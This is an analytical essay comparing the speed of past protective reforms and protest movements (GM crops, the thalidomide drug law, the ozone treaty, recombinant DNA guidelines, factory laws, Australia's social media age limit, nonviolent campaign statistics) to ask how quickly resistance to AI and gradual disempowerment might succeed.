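The first big shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in November 1996, and Greenpeace activists met them at the ports. In March of that year, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through it. European shoppers had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food, and the new beans offered them no obvious benefit. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth already had members, money and press officers across the continent. Activists also pulled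 up crops in test plots.

A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's groceries, so campaigners could change what the country ate without a new law. By the end of 1999, the main chains had promised to remove genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union introduced its first labelling rule in 1997 and approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five member governments declared that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules. Those rules, on labelling and on tracing ingredients through the supply chain, applied from April 2004. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. But in 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the growing of even approved crops, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory.

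European opponents of genetically modified crops thus obtained a halt within two years of the first big shipments and lasting rules within eight. American opponents won much less, although they had started earlier. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but Congress replaced it with a weaker national one in 2016, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. By then, more than 90% of American soybeans and maize were genetically modified. The best explanation is probably that far more American farmers already depended on the crops. European farmers had planted very little of them, so a ban cost them almost nothing, whereas a ban in the United States would have hurt most of the farmers growing the country's two largest crops.

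The speed of the European campaign is little evidence of whether it was right. A large review by the US National Academies of Sciences in 2016 found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. That finding does not settle the campaigners' other objections, including corporate control of seed, weedkiller use and the lack of choice.

### The Collingridge dilemma

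In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is still easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because other technologies have come to depend on the first one and must change with it. Collingridge used the car as an example. Few people in 1908 could have foreseen what cars would do to cities and to the air, and by the time they knew, whole economies relied on cars.

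Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that he preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialized and expensive infrastructure. Austria had to write off a power station to reverse its decision, while a farmer who regrets planting a modified seed can buy a different one the next year if it is still available.

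Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects to Collingridge's dilemma on the grounds that knowledge comes in degrees. People could foresee much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908, because they had 80 years of experience with something similar. Croy adds that Collingridge's remedy needs the foresight he rules out, because keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of what might go wrong. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a matter of degree too.

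The nuclear and crop cases also show that opponents sometimes organize before the harm is known. Collingridge was asking when society knows enough to justify control, but people organize for other reasons, such as distrust of the authorities or the lack of a choice. That makes early resistance possible, but it also leads to some false alarms. Warnings can also be wrongly ignored. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports involved a warning that led to no preventive action.

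### The pacing problem and the reach of old law

Even when people know what they want to prevent, laws may come too late. The legal scholar Gary Marchant calls this the pacing problem, "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems are then covered only by obsolete rules, or by none. In 1958, for example, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, assuming such substances were rare. Scientists soon found traces of them in many foods, but Congress didn't revise the rule for pesticide residues until 1996.

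The main objection is that a new technology often needs no new law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general rules on fraud, injury, contract and property already cover most of what people do with AI. He accepts that rulemaking is slow, but sees this as a reason not to write rules for a single technology, because they will be out of date by the time they take effect. His main example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers breaking into government and financial systems and later extended to almost any computer on the internet. On one reading, employees who checked their private email at work against company policy were breaking federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, is also confident that law can keep up, and considers it "often far ahead of technology".

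However, an old law can become less effective even if its wording stays the same. Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, lists three ways technology affects existing rules, one of which is changing the cost of breaking or enforcing them. Police officers have always been free to look at faces in a crowd. Few people minded, because no police department could afford to identify everyone, but software removed that limit.

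General law is also poorly suited to the harm that provoked the Luddites. It compensates people for fraud or injury, but losing a trade to a cheaper competitor is usually neither, so protecting the worker takes a special rule. Bennett Moses lists the need for special laws as one of four legal problems that new technology creates. The others are uncertainty, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose reasons have disappeared. Judges can settle many uncertainties as cases arise, but they are much less likely to create a new protection for a threatened trade.

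A Tudor statute banned gig mills, machines that did part of the work of Yorkshire's croppers, skilled workers who finished woollen cloth by hand. The croppers raised money to have the ban enforced, but Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809. The croppers began breaking machines early in 1812.

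## Case histories of protective reforms that came quickly

In 1962 the US Congress rewrote the country's drug law within three months of a newspaper story about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused birth defects abroad. In 2024 Australia's parliament set a minimum age for social media eight days after the government introduced the bill. Both laws followed a slower period of preparation, so their quick passage is only limited evidence that resistance to AI will arrive in time.

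| Reform | Visible sprint | Length of sprint | Earlier start | Years from earlier start to a rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | July 1962, newspaper story, to October 1962, law signed | 87 days | 1959, Senate hearings | 3 |
| Ozone treaty | May 1985, report of the ozone hole, to September 1987, Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 1974, first scientific warning | 15 |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | July 1974, call for a pause, to June 1976, guidelines | 23 months | 1971, objections to a planned experiment | 5 |
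| New York factory laws | March 1911, Triangle fire, to 1912, first laws | about a year | 1909, garment workers' strike | 3 |
| Australian minimum age | September 2024, announcement, to November 2024, law passed | 11 weeks | 2021, leak of Facebook's internal research | 4 |

The sprints averaged a little over a year, and the waits from the earlier dates averaged six. Six years is far less than the 41-year average for the six older movements described earlier, but something that doubles every two years grows eightfold in that time. Some of the lags are longer if measured from the start of the harmful change. Around 1930, companies began selling the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nearly 60 years before the treaty took effect.

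### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, he started with patents and high prices, and the hearings then exposed other problems with how companies sold medicines. He turned his findings into a bill, but in June 1962 a Senate committee cut so much from it that he denounced the result.

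Thalidomide was sold in dozens of countries. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, where a firm could market a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more. The company withdrew its application after the link to birth defects became clear in late 1961, according to Global Health NOW. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports about 17 cases in the United States, some of them caused by trial samples that doctors had handed out. About 20,000 Americans took the drug in these loosely run trials, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

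The story of how Kelsey had blocked thalidomide reached the newspapers on 15 July 1962, and President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that the law required companies to show "substantial evidence" that a drug works. That rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it using powers the FDA already had. Congress passed the bill because of the scandal, but Kefauver had written it for other reasons, and the final law left out the limits on drug patents that he had originally wanted.

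### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans by the 1960s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. OpenMind's *Whatever Happened to… the Ozone Layer Hole?* (2020) reports that a senior chemist at DuPont, the largest producer, called this "a load of rubbish". The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976. Countries including Canada and the United States introduced the first bans on CFC spray cans in 1978, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*.

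An international agreement took longer. The United Nations Environment Programme launched a plan of action in 1977, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, according to the Multilateral Fund's *The challenge*. The convention provided for cooperation on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

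Governments signed the treaty before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole, which often gets the credit for the agreement. American producers had also changed their position by then, coming out in favour of international limits in 1986. They could expect to sell the substitutes, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which held a quarter of the market, had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

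### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg put off a plan to insert genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium because other scientists objected. The virus causes tumours in rodents. The concern spread in the summer of 1973, when about 140 molecular biologists met in New Hampshire and heard how easily the new methods worked. Time's *Doomsday* reports that they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks and to publish their concern.

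Berg then convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Its open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July, asked researchers worldwide to suspend certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should resume under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

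The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response "remarkably swift", which seems fair even counting from 1971. But this was hardly a countermovement. Nobody had been hurt, and most of the people asking for limits were asking to restrict their own work. They also asked for a delay of months rather than a permanent sacrifice.

### The Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers in half an hour. Most were girls and young women. The owners had received many warnings and refused to install sprinklers, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Our History*. The historian Richard Greenwald told Kiger that no city agency was clearly responsible for factory safety.

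More than 350,000 people joined the funeral march, according to PBS. A meeting at the Metropolitan Opera House led to a Committee on Safety, which lobbied the state government in Albany. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* reports that legislators were more receptive because a fire had happened to break out in the state capitol a few days after the disaster. On 30 June a new law created a commission to investigate factories, led by the state politicians Robert Wagner and Al Smith.

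EHS Today's *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* says the New York State Factory Investigating Commission investigated nearly 2,000 factories and credits it with eight laws, followed by 25 more. The commission's own report, reproduced in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020), dates the first eight to the legislature's 1912 session, so the first reforms took about a year. Some accounts imply that these eight laws came in 1911.

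The preparation began before the fire, in November 1909, when more than 20,000 of the city's shirtwaist makers went on strike. Some of Triangle's workers asked for better fire escapes and unlocked doors. Triangle's owners held out, but the strike strengthened the garment workers' union and won it rich allies, including Anne Morgan and Alva Belmont, who hosted the meeting at the opera house. The 1874 fire at the Granite Mill in Massachusetts had also killed girls at work, but it led to no comparable reform. Such deaths did not produce laws by themselves, and New York in 1911 had people ready to press for them.

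### Australia's minimum age for social media

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents about what the company knew of harm to teenagers. According to iTnews' *Australian social media ban started with 'The Anxious Generation'*, official concern began with that leak, and psychologist Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book led to the decision to act. The Australian government announced its plan for a social media ban on 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, and introduced a bill on 21 November. Parliament passed it eight days later (Swinson, Creighton-Selvay and colleagues, 2024, *Social media bill rushed through Parliament*).

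Australia's under-16 social media ban took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, and it does not punish children or parents. Platforms have since closed or suspended more than five million accounts, according to UA.News' *Reddit challenges Australia’s under-16 social media ban in court*. But that total is a poor measure of how many children left, because a child can hold several accounts and open new ones.

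eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by the Australian regulator, compared surveys from before the law took effect and three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Use of social media with or without an account fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026). About half of the children who kept accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing. Fewer children agreed that "most kids my age use social media", down from 85% to 74%, which may matter more over time. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

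Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months. They also compared participants just below and just above the age limit and found no clear difference in use. Their planned sample of 450 was large enough to reliably detect a 45-percentage-point gap in daily use, so they could easily have missed a much smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those over 16, so the law may have had some effect.

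### Six possible accelerators

Six conditions might explain why these reforms came quickly. The ratings below are judgments, and someone else might reasonably change several of them.

| Condition | Drug law | Ozone treaty | Recombinant DNA | Factory laws | Australian age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
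| Available substitute | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Bill already drafted | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Agency able to enforce | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Support from inside the industry or field | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No condition was fully present in all five cases. Some kind of substitute was available each time, and four of the five reforms could rely at least partly on an existing agency. A finished bill was the least common condition. The table leaves out failures, but it can still help us ask which conditions would apply to AI, where a sudden accident and a slow loss of influence are very different problems.

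An AI system that caused a hospital's equipment to fail could produce identifiable victims within a day. Gradual disempowerment might never produce any, since a graduate who can't find entry-level work because those jobs are disappearing has no date of injury and may not know the cause. The ozone case is somewhat encouraging because a picture of the hole over Antarctica made an invisible harm easy to understand. Regular figures on how many decisions institutions hand to AI might also help people see the harm, though they would be less alarming than that picture.

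A handful of companies train the most capable models, so a government could respond to an accident by dealing with one or two of them, unless anyone could download and run the model involved. Slow loss of influence comes from millions of employers and officials who each decide to delegate a little more, so addressing it would be more like regulating New York's thousands of factories. Having few producers can also slow reform, because a small group can organize a lobby more easily. A few companies made nearly all American cigarettes, and Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco only in 2009, 45 years after the surgeon general's warning that smoking causes lung cancer.

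**An available substitute.** After an accident, users could return to an older system or to human staff. Human work is also the substitute for widespread delegation to AI, but it costs more and becomes scarcer as fewer people train for the jobs. DuPont could make money by selling replacements for CFCs, but it is hard to see what an AI company would sell to customers who wanted to delegate less.

**A drafted bill.** Laws written for older problems can reach AI. In November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a "digital duty of care", which covers AI chatbots as well as social media and games and requires companies to assess risks every year. Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026) cites a law firm as saying that children must also be protected from material that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages them to depend on it in place of human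 relationships. This harm is gradual, but it affects individual users. No ready-made rule exists for a society that comes to need its people less, and even critics who fear this would struggle to say what a bill should prohibit.

**An agency able to enforce.** Regulators of medicines, aircraft or electricity could act on an AI accident in their own fields, but none is responsible for ensuring that people in general keep their influence over the economy and the state. A government that replaced its own staff with AI would also be regulating itself.

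Some AI developers paused training in 2026 over safety concerns, much as Berg and his colleagues had paused their own work. A company that had just had an accident might also welcome rules that bound its rivals as well. AI companies are much less likely to support protections against people's slow loss of influence, because they earn their revenue from the delegation to AI that causes it.

A sudden accident would therefore have most of these advantages, while a slow loss of influence would have almost none. The best chance of quick reform for the slow problem may be to have a broader bill ready when an accident draws attention, as Kefauver did. That would depend on an accident happening early enough and being serious enough to move legislators without being a catastrophe.

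### What speed cost

The Montreal Protocol began with limits that were too weak to protect the ozone layer. Governments could tighten them without negotiating a new treaty, and did so from 1990 onward. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that the revisions also covered additional chemicals. The ozone layer is now recovering, and *Montreal Protocol* reports that it should return to its 1980 level across much of the world by about 2040. However, the main substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce only in 2016.

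The recombinant DNA guidelines came quickly in part because they covered little. Asilomar's participants concentrated on laboratory safety and largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The guidelines bound researchers with NIH funding, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. The NIH began to relax them in 1978, as the feared accidents did not happen. New York's factory owners fought the costs of the Triangle laws, and public enthusiasm for reform was fading by 1915, but many of the protections survived. The 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work is still in force.

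The Australian law is the clearest evidence that haste can weaken a reform. According to the Parliament of Australia, its human rights and scrutiny committees had not yet examined the bill when a Senate committee reported on it. A lawyer for Reddit told the High Court that the public had 24 hours to comment. Before the vote, Fraser and Griffiths pointed out in *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* that the text left the regulator to define "reasonable steps". The regulator published its formal guidance less than three months before the law took effect, and many platforms then failed to check users' ages.

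The government has since doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million (HeadTopics, *Reddit challenges Australia teen social media ban in High Court*). By October 2026 it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Public support had slipped from 77% to 67% by the time the law took effect (University of Sydney, *Digital policy as problem space*). In early November the High Court heard Reddit and a libertarian group argue that the law violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. The judges adjourned without setting a date for their ruling (AZB, *Australia Defends Under-16 Social Media Ban in High Court Challenge*).

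## Statistics on mass campaigns and their falling success

Some political scientists try to list every large campaign of a given kind, including the failures, to avoid studying only the winners. Their best-developed lists cover maximalist campaigns, which are mass campaigns to remove a national government, expel an occupier or win independence. About half of the nonviolent ones between 1945 and 2013 won within three years of going public, while most of the older reform movements needed decades. But such campaigns have won much less often since 2010 than in the 1990s, and overthrowing a government is a different task from regulating an industry.

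### What the datasets count

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 325 relied overwhelmingly on protests, strikes and other unarmed methods, and 303 involved organized armed resistance. Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist, helped build the main dataset behind the count, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO).

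A campaign usually counts as a success if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak, and was a cause of that result. Among the campaigns that had ended by 2019, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, 16% had limited success and 33% failed. Only 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

This definition ignores most of what happens afterwards. Egypt's 2011 uprising counts as a success because it removed Hosni Mubarak, even though the army took power again two years later. *A win or a flop?* applies a broader measure to 34 movements in authoritarian states between 2002 and 2013. It finds that protesters often got some of what they wanted, but most movements score strongly negative once the costs to their societies are included. The usual definition can also miss less visible gains. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, points out that protests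 sometimes lead rulers to change the regime themselves, because protests alter what the people around a ruler stand to gain from reform.

Campaigns are hard to sort into violent and nonviolent. About 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe, and NAVCO reserves the violent label largely for organized armed conflict, so a campaign with riots can still count as nonviolent. According to Dahl et al., reclassifying even a few campaigns can change the conclusions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the 2011 book by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that made the case for nonviolence. They report errors and results that depend on fragile statistical choices, and conclude that the data show no clear advantage for nonviolent campaigns. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. In *Data Projects*, Chenoweth lists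 an August 2026 reply, written with Stephan, whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". Opponents of AI are not choosing between unarmed protest and armed conflict, so this dispute is less important for them than how quickly unarmed campaigns win and whether they still do.

### Victories within one and three years

Ilker Kalin and colleagues timed 381 maximalist campaigns between 1945 and 2013 for their study "Speeding Up Success". Stockholm University's *Nonviolent movements not only win — they win faster* reports that 30% of the nonviolent campaigns reached their goal within a year of launch, compared with 9% of the violent ones. Within three years, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 13% of the violent ones had won.

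Nonviolent campaigns seem most likely to win in their first year. Of every 100 campaigns, 30 won within a year, and 21 of the other 70 won in the next two years. That is about 16% a year, roughly half the first-year rate, though some of the 70 had probably collapsed by then.

These times begin when a campaign goes public, which is practical because a first mass protest leaves dated news reports and years of private meetings usually don't. But starting there makes campaigns look quicker than they were. Sudan's uprising began in December 2018, and President Omar al-Bashir fell less than four months later, in April 2019. One of its main organizers, an alliance of doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals, had formally come together in 2016. Timing the uprising from its first protests leaves out that preparation, much as the 1962 American drug law looks quick without Senator Kefauver's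 hearings.

Kalin and colleagues found that campaigns with high participation at the start, or throughout, were more likely to win quickly. Kalin therefore suggests that activists may do better to build a broad base before taking visible action. This would shorten the public part of a campaign but lengthen the preparation before it, so the total time may not change much.

### The decline since the 1990s

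Nonviolent campaigns became more common in the 2010s and less successful. The figures in this table come from Chenoweth.

| Nonviolent maximalist campaigns | Earlier | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | up to 65% in the 1990s | under 34% |
| Average peak participation, share of population | 2.7% in the 1990s | 1.3% |
| Campaigns launched | 60 in 2000–2009 | 96 |
| Campaigns with a violent fringe | 30–35% from the 1970s to 2010 | over half |

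Campaigns may have won about as many victories as before, even though their success rate fell, because people launched more of them. If half of the 60 campaigns launched in the 2000s and a third of the 96 launched in the 2010s won, the totals would be 30 and 32 victories. This comparison is rough, because 24 of the campaigns that began before 2019 were still going at the end of that year.

Dahl et al. tested the decline more formally. For each year since 1900, they estimated how much more likely an autocracy was to become a democracy if it had a pro-democracy campaign of at least 1,000 people that year or in the previous two. They adjusted for income, population and how long the autocracy had lasted. For most of the twentieth century they found no clear effect. A clear effect appeared in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and faded by about 2014. About ten failed campaigns since 2010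 would have had to succeed to remove much of the drop. Mass campaigns had an unusually good record in the 1990s, so that decade may be a misleading baseline.

The Nonviolent Action Lab, the Harvard research centre that Chenoweth directs, says that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. That seems to contradict a success rate of about a third, especially since some of the remaining campaigns had limited success. The two figures probably measure different things. The one-third figure covers all nonviolent maximalist campaigns and counts a success whenever the ruler falls or the territory becomes independent. The lab's figure covers only movements that demanded democracy, and the lab may also use a stricter test of success, since it writes elsewhere about democratic values and institutions. If 34 of 100 movements brought down a ruler and ten of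 those 34 led to a lasting democracy, the success rate would be 34% by the looser test and 10% by the stricter one. The lab doesn't give the count behind its figure, so this explanation is an educated guess.

A success rate averaged over a long period can hide the decline. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, report that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns (46%) succeeded between 1990 and 2020. This average combines the high success rate of the 1990s with the much lower rate of the 2010s.

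Campaigns for reforms are closer to the case of AI. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) introduces a dataset of 2,734 episodes of protest and conflict around the world between 1955 and 2018, covering both reform campaigns and maximalist ones. Each episode lasted more than a week, involved at least 1,000 people and appeared in English-language sources. Chenoweth (2025), in a talk about this research in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, said that over the past couple of decades outright victories by reform movements had stayed about as common as before, while defeats had become more common and significant concessions rarer. The decline in partial wins is a bad sign for campaigns that want new regulations, because they seldom get everything they ask for.

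### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite Chenoweth's finding that governments have almost always given way when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), one organizer says it has become "kind of a golden rule". In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School (2025) puts turnout at that year's "No Kings" protests against President Trump at 2 to 4.8 million people, roughly 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, and counts the protests among the largest in the country's history.

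Chenoweth has cautioned that the 3.5% rule describes past campaigns and does not predict future ones, according to Resilience's *What determines the success of movements today?* (2023). Bahrain's uprising passed the threshold and lost, and most successful campaigns never reached it, according to cmarmitage's *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*. Where the rule held, large crowds may have been partly a result of success, since people are more willing to join once a government looks likely to fall. A movement that gathered 3.5% of the population just to reach the threshold might therefore not get the same result.

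The rule is even less informative about ordinary legislation. The thalidomide disaster led to a new drug law without a mass campaign, while the Chartists collected millions of signatures and still lost. Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining an uprising, but even very large numbers of supporters do not give a movement a way to make legislators act.

### Whether digital organizing is to blame

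The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers the best-known explanation for why large modern protests often achieve little. Her book *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) compares them with events such as the 1963 March on Washington, whose organizers spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system. This tedious work taught them to settle disputes and make decisions together. A movement that gathers an equally large crowd through social media in a few days skips this practice, so it reaches its first crisis without an agreed way to change tactics, choose negotiators or decide whether to accept an offer.

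Tufekci observed the 2013 protests in Istanbul, where protesters occupied Gezi Park to stop its redevelopment. The government met some of them and made an offer, but the protesters had no agreed representatives and no quick way to answer. Police cleared the park within days. Tufekci also argues that a large crowd now reveals much less about what its organizers can do next than it once did. A government that saw a huge march in 1963 could infer that the organizers were able to do other difficult things too.

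Other evidence supports parts of this. *With age comes wisdom*, a study of campaigns between 1945 and 2013, argues that diverse movements need time together to build trust and make better decisions. Experts polled for Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement. Chenoweth agrees that digital organizing is good at assembling people quickly but bad at building organizations that can plan and negotiate, and adds that it makes surveillance easier. None of this shows that digital tools caused the overall decline. Experiments on online participation test more directly whether easy support leads to commitment.

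The timing is a problem for Tufekci's explanation. Chenoweth and Shay (2022), in *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, date the fall in success to 2001, three years before Facebook existed. Dahl et al. also found that identifiable leaders or organizations became less common during the most successful decades and more common again after 2010, the opposite of what one would expect if leaderless organizing explained the decline. Their measure is crude, since a movement can have well-known organizers who can't get its members to agree. But armed campaigns have become less successful too, with only 8% succeeding since 2010, and rapid recruitment through social media probably explains few of those failures.

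**Better repression.** In 2020 Chenoweth thought the most convincing reasons for the decline lay in the movements themselves, but in the 2025 talk they put much more weight on governments having learned how uprisings win. Rulers now train soldiers to see protesters as foreign agents, pay their inner circle in advance and split the security forces so that if one unit defects, the others don't follow. They jail selected activists instead of shooting into crowds, because public brutality often brings more people onto the streets. During the resistance to Myanmar's coup, the authorities shut off the internet to stop people organizing, then turned it back on when they wanted news of an atrocity to spread.

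Dahl et al. found that autocracies with mass campaigns used less physical repression in the 2010s than in the 1980s, when campaigns had more success. This counts against the idea that success fell because governments became more violent, but more selective repression would produce the same pattern.

**Smaller crowds.** Average participation halved between the 1990s and the 2010s by Chenoweth's figures, and larger campaigns generally win more often. But Dahl et al., using a different dataset that rates campaign size on a six-level scale, found that campaigns shrank when they were most successful and grew again after 2010. They also suggest that part of the apparent shrinkage may come from better reporting of small movements. Because the data conflict, little of the fall in success can be attributed to smaller crowds.

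**Reliance on marches.** A march is easier to improvise than a general strike, but it usually puts less pressure on a government. Chenoweth gives the example of Hong Kong's hospital workers, who went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China against the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. This explanation fits well with Tufekci's, since a strike requires more trust and preparation than a demonstration.

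If organizing becomes easier, more movements with little chance of winning will try, and the average success rate will fall even if strong movements win as often as before. Suppose 60 strong campaigns win half the time, which gives 30 victories. Adding 36 weak campaigns, of which only three win, lowers the success rate from 50% to 34%, close to the real figure for the 2010s. In that case, digital tools would have lowered the rate without making any movement worse off. To test this, researchers would have to compare campaigns with similar resources from different decades. The evidence from Dahl et al. on campaign size and leadership gives this explanation little support so far, although those are only two signs of strength.

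Dahl et al. suspect that international politics played a large part. In the 1980s and 1990s the United States became less willing to protect friendly dictators from their own people, and the Soviet Union stopped propping up its allies. More recently, rulers under pressure have been able to turn to China for money and diplomatic support. This could explain why campaigns did badly both before the 1980s and after 2010, while social media cannot explain the earlier period. Dahl et al. have not tested this explanation.

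Tufekci's thesis is probably better at explaining what happens to a movement after it has filled the streets than at explaining the worldwide decline.

### The youth uprisings of 2024 and 2025

Young people in several countries have since brought down governments remarkably quickly, often after organizing online.

| Country | Protests begin | Leader loses power | Days | Situation in January 2026 |
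|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 35 | Interim government preparing elections and a referendum on the constitution |
| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 | Interim government preparing elections for March |
| Madagascar | 25 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 19 | Military government |

The leaders fell after an average of 18 days. By the usual definition all three uprisings succeeded, and they would be among the fastest in any dataset. Political change after that was much slower. In January 2026, 17 months after Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh, the country was still preparing to vote on constitutional changes. Madagascar's protesters had first demanded reliable water and electricity, and Chenoweth and Cebul considered it unclear whether they would resist the military government if it met that demand.

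Bangladesh's protesters won a specific reform before they won power. They began by opposing a rule that reserved many government jobs for certain groups, especially the descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. On 21 July 2024, three weeks after the protests began, the Supreme Court cut the reserved share to 7%. By then police had killed many protesters, and the concession came too late to keep Hasina in power. The campaign for this reform took longer than three weeks, because students had already campaigned against the same quotas in 2018, and the government had dropped them until a court restored them in June 2024.

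Nepal doesn't fit Tufekci's thesis neatly. After the prime minister resigned, young activists used the chat service Discord to discuss and choose an interim leader, so a digital tool helped them make decisions as well as gather. But the movement couldn't control its own crowds. Rioters burned down the parliament and the homes of politicians, and dozens of people died. Madagascar fits the thesis better, because the army, not the protesters, took over from the president.

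These three countries are also a poor sample, because the table includes only countries where the government fell. Kenya's president withdrew a tax bill in June 2024, about a week after protests against it began, but he stayed in power, and police killed dozens of protesters. Moroccan authorities arrested thousands of people. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the election in late 2025 killed more than a thousand people. Serbian students had protested for over a year by January 2026, and their president was still in office. The three uprisings show that a fast victory is still possible, but not that campaigns have started to win more often again.

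Chenoweth and Cebul find that young people's participation usually helps campaigns succeed. Between 1990 and 2020, campaigns won 56% of the time when young people made up a large share of front-line participants, compared with 46% overall. They also cite a study that found no link between youth participation in protests and lower youth unemployment in the following years. Many young people in these movements were protesting partly about their economic prospects, which a change of leader did not reliably improve.

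### From overthrowing governments to regulating companies

A campaign for regulation has to win in a different way from an uprising. A ruler depends on soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out orders, and an uprising often succeeds when enough of them stop. In Serbia in 2000, police officers ordered to fire on demonstrators pretended not to hear. An AI company depends in a roughly similar way on skilled staff it can't easily replace, some of whom may share the critics' concerns. Customers, investors and courts can also put pressure on it. But a company can lose an argument with its staff and still comply with every law, so opponents who want a binding rule also have to persuade a legislature or a regulator.

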